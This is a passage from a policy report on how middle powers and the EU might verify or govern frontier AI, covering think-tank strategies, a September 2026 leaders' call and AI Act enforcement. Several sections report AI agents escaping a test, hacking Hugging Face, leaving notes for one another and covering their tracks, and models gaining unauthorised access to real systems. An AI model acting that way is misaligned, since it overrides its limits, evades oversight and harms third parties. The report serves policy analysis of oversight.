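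The two axes of this scheme measure what a country can obtain and how soon. Neither accounts for verification, and a dangerous model would occupy the same position as a safe one.

### Sharing factories, forming a club, adopting faster

*Middle power AI agency* (September 2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, also cites the June suspension. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea work together on AI for factories, transport, hospitals and power grids, where American companies are less entrenched than in general-purpose models. China would be a strong competitor, since it accounted for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The paper therefore recommends focusing on areas where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price, such as water supply or telecommunications.

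The partners would share expensive things such as large training runs and compute, and each would keep control of its own applications. Brookings calls this "modular sovereignty". Members would get access to the shared facilities in proportion to what they put in. To create demand, governments would commit part of their purchasing to the coalition's suppliers. EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods and services a year, while the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" are being offered up to €10 billion of public money.

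This would not have prevented June's disruption, and it would only partly protect against the next one. Noetra, the Japanese project that is the obvious starting point, plans to train its robotics models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could restrict the hardware instead of the model. Brookings acknowledges this weakness and suggests stockpiling chips and keeping open models as a fallback. It also disagrees with Carnegie about leverage. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory chips and materials that American companies need, but Brookings warns that using these as leverage would invite a confrontation. The Commission mentioned none of these supplies in public in June, as Brookings would have wished.

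Brookings lists testing among the activities members might share, but it doesn't propose inspecting American or Chinese programmes. It defines the danger as subordination to whoever controls the systems. A country can reduce that danger by having alternatives, which inspecting a foreign laboratory doesn't provide.

The ECFR's February commentary *Capability club* reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise, that most middle powers are uninterested in governing AI. If that is right, a club of AI middle powers will attract members by promising them capability, and few members will want to use its influence to push for inspections.

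The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning*, by Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, recommends that middle powers take the easier course of concentrating on adoption, which means getting businesses and public services to use AI well. It argues that they were never going to win the frontier race and do not control whether or how frontier AI gets built, but that they have functioning industries and bureaucracies that AI could transform. Adoption has plenty of room to grow. A European Central Bank study, summarised by PYMNTS, found that 70 per cent of surveyed firms used AI but that only 7 per cent of euro-area firms used it intensively. Inspection matters little to this strategy, because a state that accepts that others will decide how AI gets built has no particular use for a report on how they are building it.

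The Carnegie Endowment (2026) published its paper in February, four months before the suspension. The suspension exposed a problem with it, because the countries that adopt American models most thoroughly lose the most when Washington withdraws them. Reed interviewed Leicht on 19 June, while the suspension was in force, about what middle powers should do, and summarises his view of a joint frontier project as promising but unlikely to happen. Leicht instead suggests that each country ask what will stay scarce if intelligence becomes abundant, and specialise in that. He concedes that the United States would still hold more leverage.

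### Guarantees in exchange for help

Forethought wants the democracies that help the United States against China to receive guaranteed access to American models in return. It reasons that AI is most productive when combined with other inputs, most of which are outside the United States. Most of the economic value that AI adds should therefore arise abroad if other countries can use the models, which makes access worth bargaining for. Forethought also suggests that middle powers host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access, use so much frontier AI that developers could not afford to lose them as customers, and buy shares in the companies.

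The June order is a hard test for these suggestions. It applied to foreigners wherever they were, so a data centre in Norway running Fable 5 could not lawfully have served Norwegians. Heavy use and shareholdings would have given foreigners influence over Anthropic, but the company already opposed the order. It called the order a misunderstanding and objected that it was not grounded in technical facts, but complied the same evening. To survive a similar order, a guarantee would have to come from the US government, which would have to believe that breaking it would have serious consequences for the US. A large data centre abroad might help persuade it, since the host country could switch the data centre off. Chatham House accepts that aligning with one superpower offers stability and speed, but warns that junior partners have few options when the superpower's priorities change.

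Forethought's exchange requires little verification of the United States, because it is based on the assumption that an American victory under the right terms is a good outcome. The concern is whether Washington keeps its promise of access, and an ally would know the promise had been broken as soon as its users couldn't log in.

Even a government that cares only about access has a reason to want a role in testing. On 12 June the United States decided alone that a model was too dangerous for foreigners to use. If testers from several countries had been able to examine Amazon's findings, the allies might have had grounds to contest the order, or learned that it was justified. An international testing body would only need to examine models, which is easier than monitoring whole data centres, and governments could support it without believing that AI might escape human control.

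### When the makers lose control

All these strategies treat a frontier model as a valuable product that its owner might withhold. If the developer lost control of a superintelligence, neither a guaranteed contract nor a monopoly on a vital chip component would protect a country, because the developer could not keep its promises and cutting off its supply of parts would come too late.

Some of the strategies could even increase this danger. Hosting data centres for frontier developers gives them more compute, and investing in these developers gives them more money. A successful joint training programme would add another developer that somebody ought to check.

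A month after the controls ended, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It planned to work with METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. The incidents were failures in the models' behaviour, which no access agreement would have prevented, and the public learned of them because the company reported them. They were far less serious than a runaway superintelligence and do not prove that one is coming.

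Leicht and Ball could answer that middle powers can't stop such a system, so they may as well become richer and better organised in the meantime. This may underestimate middle powers' bargaining power. A state that can hold up deliveries of lithography machines can ask for inspectors as well as a licence to use a model. It could use this leverage to negotiate a verified limit before an uncontrolled AI exists, though the leverage would not help against one that already existed.

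Whether it would do so depends on its chances of success as well as its fears. State A in the worked example mainly fears losing control of AI and puts the net value of a verified limit at 4. Suppose that guaranteed access is worth 3 to it and that it can use its leverage only once. If it has a 90 per cent chance of winning the guarantee and a 30 per cent chance of winning the limit, asking for access is worth 0.9×3 = 2.7 and asking for the limit is worth 0.3×4 = 1.2, so it asks for access. It would ask for the limit only if it put the chance of winning it above about two in three.

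These numbers are invented, but they show why a government that fears runaway AI might still have said nothing about verification after June: it expected Washington and Beijing to refuse. Such a government should become more willing to speak up when many others ask at the same time, because a joint request is harder to refuse and each government risks less by making it.

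## The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI models

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb published a statement of fewer than 300 words that 20 other leaders and ministers had also signed. The signatories wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and UN members to consider an international institution with some role in verification.

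### The intrusion that prompted it

In July hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and software. The agents left notes for one another and tried to cover their tracks, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked other organisations during testing. The leaders' statement named no company but referred to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) gave Hugging Face as the well-known case.

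People inside the industry then added to the alarm. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that on 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10 per cent. Days later the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. In response, Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

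### Three requests

The leaders' official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks. It doesn't specify who would make the testing mandatory or how much access is enough, though Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just suggested giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

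The request also does not cover how companies contain models during testing. The July intrusion happened when OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a rule that companies must test models before release would not have stopped them, but a rule on containment might have.

The second request is for governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and "trusted evaluation". Sharing reports is probably the easiest to start, since it needs no new institution. But most incidents at frontier developers will first come to light in the United States or China, and if those two governments didn't take part, the shared reports would depend on what companies chose to publish.

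In the third, the leaders ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating" an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A government could "explore" this just by attending a meeting. The phrase "enable verification" does not specify who would do the verifying. The institution might employ its own inspectors, supply tools with which states check each other, or approve private auditors. A small country would learn a lot from the institution's inspectors if they reported to all members, but might learn nothing if states checked each other.

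Some news reports made the request sound firmer than it was. According to *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, on the Swiss site cash.ch, the institution would set binding standards and carry out checks. According to NTB's summary, which the Norwegian broadcaster NRK published in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, it would summon states that cross the limits. The English text refers instead to AI abilities crossing a threshold, which could happen without anyone breaking a rule.

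Suppose the institution exists and its members have set a threshold at a model that can break into a hospital's network without human help. A company finds in its own tests that its newest model can do this. The institution might never hear of it, because the leaders asked governments to share reports of incidents, and an ability that nobody has misused is not an incident. If it did hear, it would call the states together, but the statement contains nothing on what they could do next.

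As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the signatories did not create an agency, define the thresholds or set up a compulsory testing regime. They also mentioned no inspectors, budget or sanctions, and named no state to be checked. The eight non-aligned governments of 1962 had at least described a commission, though their plan ran into trouble over whether its scientists could insist on entry, a question that does not arise in 2026 because the call is too general.

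Because the call was general, governments could agree to it faster than they could have accepted an inspection protocol. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that he texted Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, and that Carney replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes.

### Who signed

| Group | Signatories on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU members | Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Pedro Sánchez (Spain) |
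| EU institution | Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission) |
| Other European states | Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Maia Sandu (Moldova) |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan) |
| Africa | William Ruto (Kenya), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
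| Asia-Pacific and North America | Anthony Albanese (Australia), Lawrence Wong (Singapore), Mark Carney (Canada) |

The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The double signature probably explains why *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries.

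The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the call, nor did other large economies including Brazil, Italy and South Korea. Of the 17 middle powers under Leicht's G20 definition, only five signed on the first day: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Most signatories had less economic weight than the term "middle power" usually implies.

Some coverage made it look as if France had joined the call. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, Wall Street Journal, 2026) described texts between the leaders of Canada, France and Norway as signs of an emerging alliance. But the French trade press reported that France had not signed (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*), or had not signed "yet" (ChannelNews, *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation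 mondiale*, 2026). ChannelNews guessed that France preferred to launch its own text, which it did in November. Britain wanted to work through the G20, which it will chair in 2027.

The statement stayed open for endorsement, and later counts are higher but harder to check. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting held by Støre and Stubb on 28 October, according to the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. Two days later, PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarised a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who wrote that more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call, though they may have been counting the people at the meeting. Romania's foreign minister attended and offered his country's expertise, but reports of his remarks do not mention a signature. The 22 names of 21 September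 are the only firm list, and the larger figure suggests that up to about a dozen more governments had joined or shown interest by the end of October.

### What the signatories feared

The leaders opened with a line on AI's benefits, then cited systems that had escaped their safeguards and warned that development could outpace governments' ability to manage it. Their central demand, that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", expresses the safety motive.

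Access is the call's second concern. The leaders wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and they wanted every region to have the expertise to evaluate models. They did not ask for chips or guaranteed use of models. Under these proposals, a country that lost access to Fable 5 in June would have got help judging whether the model was dangerous, but no right to keep using it. Von der Leyen signed the call three months after her Commission protested about the June order.

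The leaders did not mention domination by the United States or China, or by a few companies. The omission is weak evidence of what they believe, since they hoped for more signatures and many of them depend on Washington for their defence. Støre came closer to the subject when he told the Wall Street Journal that he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered. Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, told NRK that there was no alternative to diplomacy when the research frontier lay with a few companies in a few countries. Both men were describing concentrated power as an obstacle to managing risk, and neither said that he feared American rule.

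The two initiators also differed a little over speed. According to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, Støre said development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that keeps them under control. Stubb said the world could compete, cooperate or slow development down, and that he thought cooperation was best. The Straits Times noted that the statement does not openly suggest a slowdown.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he wanted his country to benefit from AI but that safeguards needed international cooperation because the risks crossed borders. His case carries slightly more weight than most because Singapore already runs an AI Safety Institute that develops evaluation tools. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital development, said cooperation had to be backed by such practical work. She also welcomed a mention of the institute in an OpenAI article on safety standards,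 so the work may bring Singapore some standing with the developers.

The countries' alliances offer another clue to their motives. In the worked example, State B, which mainly feared domination, lost interest in verification once an ally was likely to win the race. Eleven of the 20 countries are in NATO with the United States, yet they asked for oversight of a field that American companies lead. That fits a concern for safety better than a fear of domination, unless they no longer trust Washington to behave as an ally. However, signing required so little of a government that one with no strong view could also have done it.

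### The comparison with the IAEA

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA in comments to the Norwegian newspaper VG, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The official text does not name the IAEA. The comparison is useful in one respect, because the states that founded the IAEA in 1957 wanted it both to spread civilian nuclear technology and to keep that technology out of weapons, and the 2026 signatories also paired oversight with wider access to AI's benefits.

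The comparison with nuclear weapons works less well for inspection. IAEA inspectors mostly track material they can weigh, and they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. There is no equivalent unit for an AI model's ability, and testers using different methods can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

An AI agency would also have to inspect the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI, whereas the IAEA exempts the nuclear powers. The IAEA's board can refer a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations, but the United States and China can each veto Council action. The General Assembly could set up an AI body over both countries' objections, but it could not make either of them admit inspectors.

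Støre might reply that the IAEA also started modestly. It had existed for eleven years when states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the basis for its compulsory inspections. If an AI agency took as long to gain similar powers, it would not have them until the late 2030s, and the leaders themselves warned that AI was already moving too fast.

### Welcomes and objections

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call on the day it appeared and repeated its request for an institution almost word for word, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Five days earlier he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats. He has no power to create the institution. In New York the day after the call appeared, Donald Trump, the American president, rejected any international scheme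 to govern AI.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, thought the leaders too cautious. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called the week's appeals inspiring but demanded that every country act immediately. Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, set out four measures. Companies should need a licence before they develop a system and again before they release it. They should be liable for harm, and their executives should face criminal charges if the harm is serious. Governments should halt the most dangerous work, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Companies that fail basic safety requirements should lose access to the market. On 28 September Mark Brakel, the institute's director of policy, responded to the call by again urging governments to put pressure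 on companies over recursive self-improvement.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objected that governments are losing control of the companies that make AI, not of the technology. He warned that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the American government could instead enforce existing European legislation and laws against computer intrusion, and that the threat of prison or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible conduct.

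Both critics want national laws to control frontier models now. That is reasonable for the EU, which has a large market, or for the United States, which has the companies, but Norway, Kenya or Moldova could do much less. A developer could leave a small market and continue training, and the people there would still share the risk. The objection about time is stronger, because the signatories could have promised to pass binding rules at home while the talks went on, and they did not.

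### From New York to Geneva

The call was soon one of several overlapping efforts. On 23 September the Security Council held a meeting on AI at France's request. ChannelNews reported that Amodei told the Council that states needed evaluation and verification systems to see what frontier models can do and to check that everyone was keeping their commitments. He heads a company that such a regime would cover, and he described verification between states more plainly than the 22 leaders had. Later that week the United States and China agreed on an emergency line for AI incidents, in talks that included no other countries.

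Støre and Stubb's own first follow-up to the call was an online meeting in October. Støre said participants agreed that governments could not ignore the warnings about AI. Experts from interested states would study how to make the use of AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. A Romanian account, Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026), mentions thematic groups where countries could share experience. Romania's concerns were cyberattacks, disinformation and military uses of AI, which suggests that the initiative could attract new members while its focus shifts away from the risk of losing control of AI.

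On 9 November President Macron of France gathered governments and companies for a second declaration, the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had signed the Norwegian and Finnish call in September, and the declaration credits that call with helping to lay the groundwork. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and Hugging Face.

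The Paris signatories were more specific than the September ones about testing. According to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments planned secure channels for whistleblowers. The parties also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a common format.

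Their international commitments were more modest. They promised to study a mechanism for international cooperation and to comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise. For most of the American developers, that authority would presumably be the US government, which had already become the outside checker after the June suspension.

Within a day, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Still, the companies have made public promises that outsiders can check, such as letting independent experts examine a model before its release.

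In June 2027, Geneva will host the next in a series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive there with a common agenda and clear limits on frontier development. They propose pooling money for safety institutes, sharing test facilities and monitoring incidents jointly. Most forcefully, they propose making access to the members' combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. The 27 countries of the European Union, including Finland, could make that threat together, but Norway could not make it alone.

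## The European Union, which checks foreign developers through its market

When Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call, her European Commission, the EU's executive, already had legal power over American and Chinese developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access from companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and to fine those that refuse. Few developers would want to lose a market of about 450 million people.

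The EU's power to check foreign developers comes from the AI Act of 2024. According to Article 1, in the text kept by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, the Act's purpose is to improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in which it promised a "clear, simple, and innovation-friendly" implementation of the Act. Runaway AI is not the main concern of either document.

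Von der Leyen sounded much more alarmed in her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she warned that models in development would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and wanted developers to slow work on AI that helps to build its own successors. She promised to work with Canada and Britain on evaluating and verifying models. She also said Europe needed its own AI capabilities, particularly for national security, and could come out ahead by using AI well in factories and hospitals even if others built the leading models.

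Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, is responsible both for checking foreign models and for helping Europe to replace them.

### What the Commission can demand

The Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most models count as general-purpose if they can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times as high.

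Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including by simulated attack, and reduce the dangers they find. Those dangers include chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear incidents, models that escape human control, hacking, manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

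The Act does not limit a model's computation or ability, so a very capable model can lawfully be sold in Europe if its developer has good safeguards. The Commission therefore checks whether a company has dealt properly with its model's risks, whereas an inspector under a treaty limit would check whether the model was allowed at all.

The European Commission's AI Office can first ask a company for information to check its account. Before the office can evaluate the model itself, the current official text of *Article 92* requires it to consult a board of national representatives. The office must also show either that the information it received was insufficient for judging compliance or that it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It can then request access through an API (the interface that customers' software uses)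 or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

This falls well short of the mandatory pre-deployment testing in the September call, because the developer does the routine testing and officials step in when they have a reason.

If an evaluation raises serious concern, *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request safeguards. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. After hearing the provider's side, it can fine the provider for breaking the safety rules, refusing access or giving misleading answers. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

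A hypothetical company with worldwide sales of €30 billion, a fifth of them in Europe, would face a maximum fine of €900 million but would lose €6 billion a year in sales if it were shut out of the European market. Withdrawal is therefore the bigger threat, but it would take the model away from European firms and hospitals, as Lutnick's order did in June, when the Commission protested. The threat is most believable when Europeans have a good substitute for the model. Withdrawing a model like Mythos 5 to punish Anthropic would also hurt the people who defend European power grids.

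### The requests of August 2026

Before August the Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. In the spring it wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers started.

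The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia within a month of the powers taking effect. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but at least some went out earlier, because Borak (2026) reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

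Virkkunen told the Polish broadcaster TVN24 that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about twenty. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. The safety questions covered protecting models against theft and misuse, independent evaluation, and monitoring after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work.

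Lawyers and Mondaq have described the requests as binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, according to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, Article 101 of the Act allows a fine for failing to comply with an information request under Article 91, and makes no exception for simple requests. The requests were therefore probably binding, though a company that wanted to refuse could cite the title to argue that they were not.

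The European Commission says its first choice is informal "technical compliance dialogues", and it keeps its formal powers for cases in which talking fails. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French organisation that campaigns for AI risk management, told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

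Staffing may determine whether the EU can check foreign developers before legal theory does. In the spring, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* reported that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people in September, fewer than four for each of the ten companies that received safety questions. Virkkunen says models are now so advanced that evaluating them takes top experts and a lot of time. The group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

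### A model that never goes on sale

Suppose an American laboratory trains a model well above the 10^25 threshold. The model is exceptionally good at AI research, and the laboratory decides to keep it for internal use.

A developer in California may at first let only its staff use a new model, to design the next one. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* exempts research, development and prototyping before a model's release. The Commission also says that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but its FAQ defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market. A laboratory with no plan to sell its model can therefore argue that it is not a provider and need not notify the Commission.

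If the laboratory then uses the model internally, for example to handle difficult queries for a chatbot it sells in France, the Act probably applies. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union.

The difficult cases lie between these two, such as a model that runs the laboratory's internal security and writes most of its code but that no customer ever uses. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97* exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". This does not settle the question in the Commission's favour, because recitals guide judges in interpreting a law and do not create duties of their own. This one also discusses models that the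 provider has built into a system already on the market or in service.

Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined the argument that internal use falls outside the Act. The argument rests on the article on scope, which mentions only "placing on the market" for models, while for AI systems it also mentions "putting into service", which includes a company's own use. Apollo Research finds this unpersuasive because a frontier laboratory generally builds a model into a larger system, with tools and permissions, before its staff use it. That reasoning is sensible, but the definition of putting into service refers to own use *in the Union*, so the reasoning applies more clearly to a laboratory's Dublin office than to its headquarters in San Francisco.

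The laboratory then builds a version solely for the US Defense Department. The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them (*Article 2*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text). The Commission can examine any civilian version the laboratory also sells in Europe, but it has no right to ask what the Defense Department's version can do.

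Finally, two years later, the laboratory releases the original model in Europe. All the duties now apply, and to some extent they cover the period before release, because Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, includes risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission could ask how the laboratory had contained the model during those two years, but if the model had escaped in the first year, the Commission would be asking at least a year after the escape.

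In April 2026, when Anthropic's cyber models were not available in the EU, Regnier told reporters that the company had still committed itself to the EU's code of practice, which he said included a duty to assess and reduce risks, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. The code is a voluntary document on how to comply with the Act, so the Commission was relying on a promise that Anthropic had chosen to make. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also signed the code, but Meta did not, according to Soares. Anthropic's position changed in June, when it let organisations in France and other countries use Mythos Preview. Giving a model to European users, even free of charge, probably counts as placing it on the market.

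A developer can reduce its exposure to the Act by keeping its best model away from Europeans. The Act is therefore poorly suited to a government that mainly fears a decisive strategic advantage, since such an advantage is most likely to come from a secret or military programme. It is more useful against accidents in products that Europeans use, and moderately useful against accidents in the laboratories that make those products. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission after the summer's hacking incidents, Commission officials told Foo (2026), even though the incidents had happened during the companies' own tests.

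### Paying for independence

The Union is also responding to American dominance by building its own AI capacity. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, most of it private. It set aside €20 billion for gigafactories, data centres with roughly 100,000 advanced chips each. Five gigafactories would hold about 500,000 chips, which is within Epoch AI's estimated range for the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025, although the European chips would be newer and faster.

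The tender offers up to €10 billion of public money, or up to €2 billion for each of five sites. The chips for one site would cost €3 billion at an assumed €30,000 each, excluding the building and electricity. Private investors must supply the rest, and they will want customers. Von der Leyen promised in her September speech to increase the EU's computing power further, but gave no figures.

Most of these chips would presumably be American, so Washington could still cut off the hardware, as it could under Brookings' plan. Virkkunen nevertheless told TVN24 that the most important thing was to speed up the creation of European models "so that we are not dependent" on China and the United States.

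The American-led Pax Silica initiative divided Europeans over how to handle that dependence. France resisted joining. It has Mistral AI and a long tradition of guarding its technological independence from Washington, which probably made the drawbacks of membership look greater in Paris than in Brussels. The Union joined anyway in late June 2026, within three weeks of the order that cut off Fable 5. This could be seen as a capitulation, but a buyer with few alternatives would also join to stay on good terms with its supplier while it looks for another.

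### American complaints

The Trump administration regards the EU's rules as a burden aimed at American companies. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. At a G20 innovation meeting in early September, American officials urged other countries to avoid the European approach. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said he favoured cooperation but that Washington would not let others regulate American companies so much that they failed to beat China, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*.

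Virkkunen answered that the United States and Europe often end up with the same safeguards. She told Axios (2026) that in the United States these tend to emerge through state laws and court cases, while Europe legislates all at once. She has also argued that good regulation helps innovation because people are readier to use technology they trust.

The complaint that the AI Act discriminates against American companies is weak. The Act's thresholds depend on computation, the August requests also went to European and Chinese companies, and Mistral AI has to comply too. American companies get most of the scrutiny because they build most of the leading models, as would happen under any neutral rule about powerful models. Puzder's objection is harder to answer because it does not rest on unfairness. If Washington believes it must win a race, it will resent being delayed almost as much even when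 the rules are fair.

The Commission's own ambitions also give the Americans some grounds for suspicion, because it wants the leaders to slow down and European model development to speed up, as a competitor would.

### Safety abroad, sovereignty at home

In September von der Leyen endorsed a possible new international institution. At a conference in Dublin that month, Virkkunen pointed out that EU law already obliged companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model. She added that this was not true elsewhere and that global rules were "really necessary". On 29 September, after Trump had rejected global regulation and called fears of existential risk a hoax, she said that the Commission would keep seeking an international agreement and enforce its own rules in the meantime, according to the Armenian report *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել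 գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (mitk.am, 2026). She also called the Act a solid framework.

The two women agree more than the contrast suggests. Virkkunen considers the Act adequate for models on the European market, but someone who shares that view could still want an institution with wider reach, as the case of the Californian laboratory shows.

The Commission's safety motive looks real, because it has accepted drawbacks to act on it. It questioned powerful companies weeks after Trump's threats, and the duties fall on European developers too. The sovereignty motive looks at least as strong, judging by what the Commission asked for in June. In the worked example, the Commission would sit between State A, which fears runaway AI, and State B, which fears being ruled from abroad. A regime in which only Washington and Beijing inspected each other would serve both motives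 badly, since the Commission can already question American companies and would be unlikely to give that up in return for assurances.

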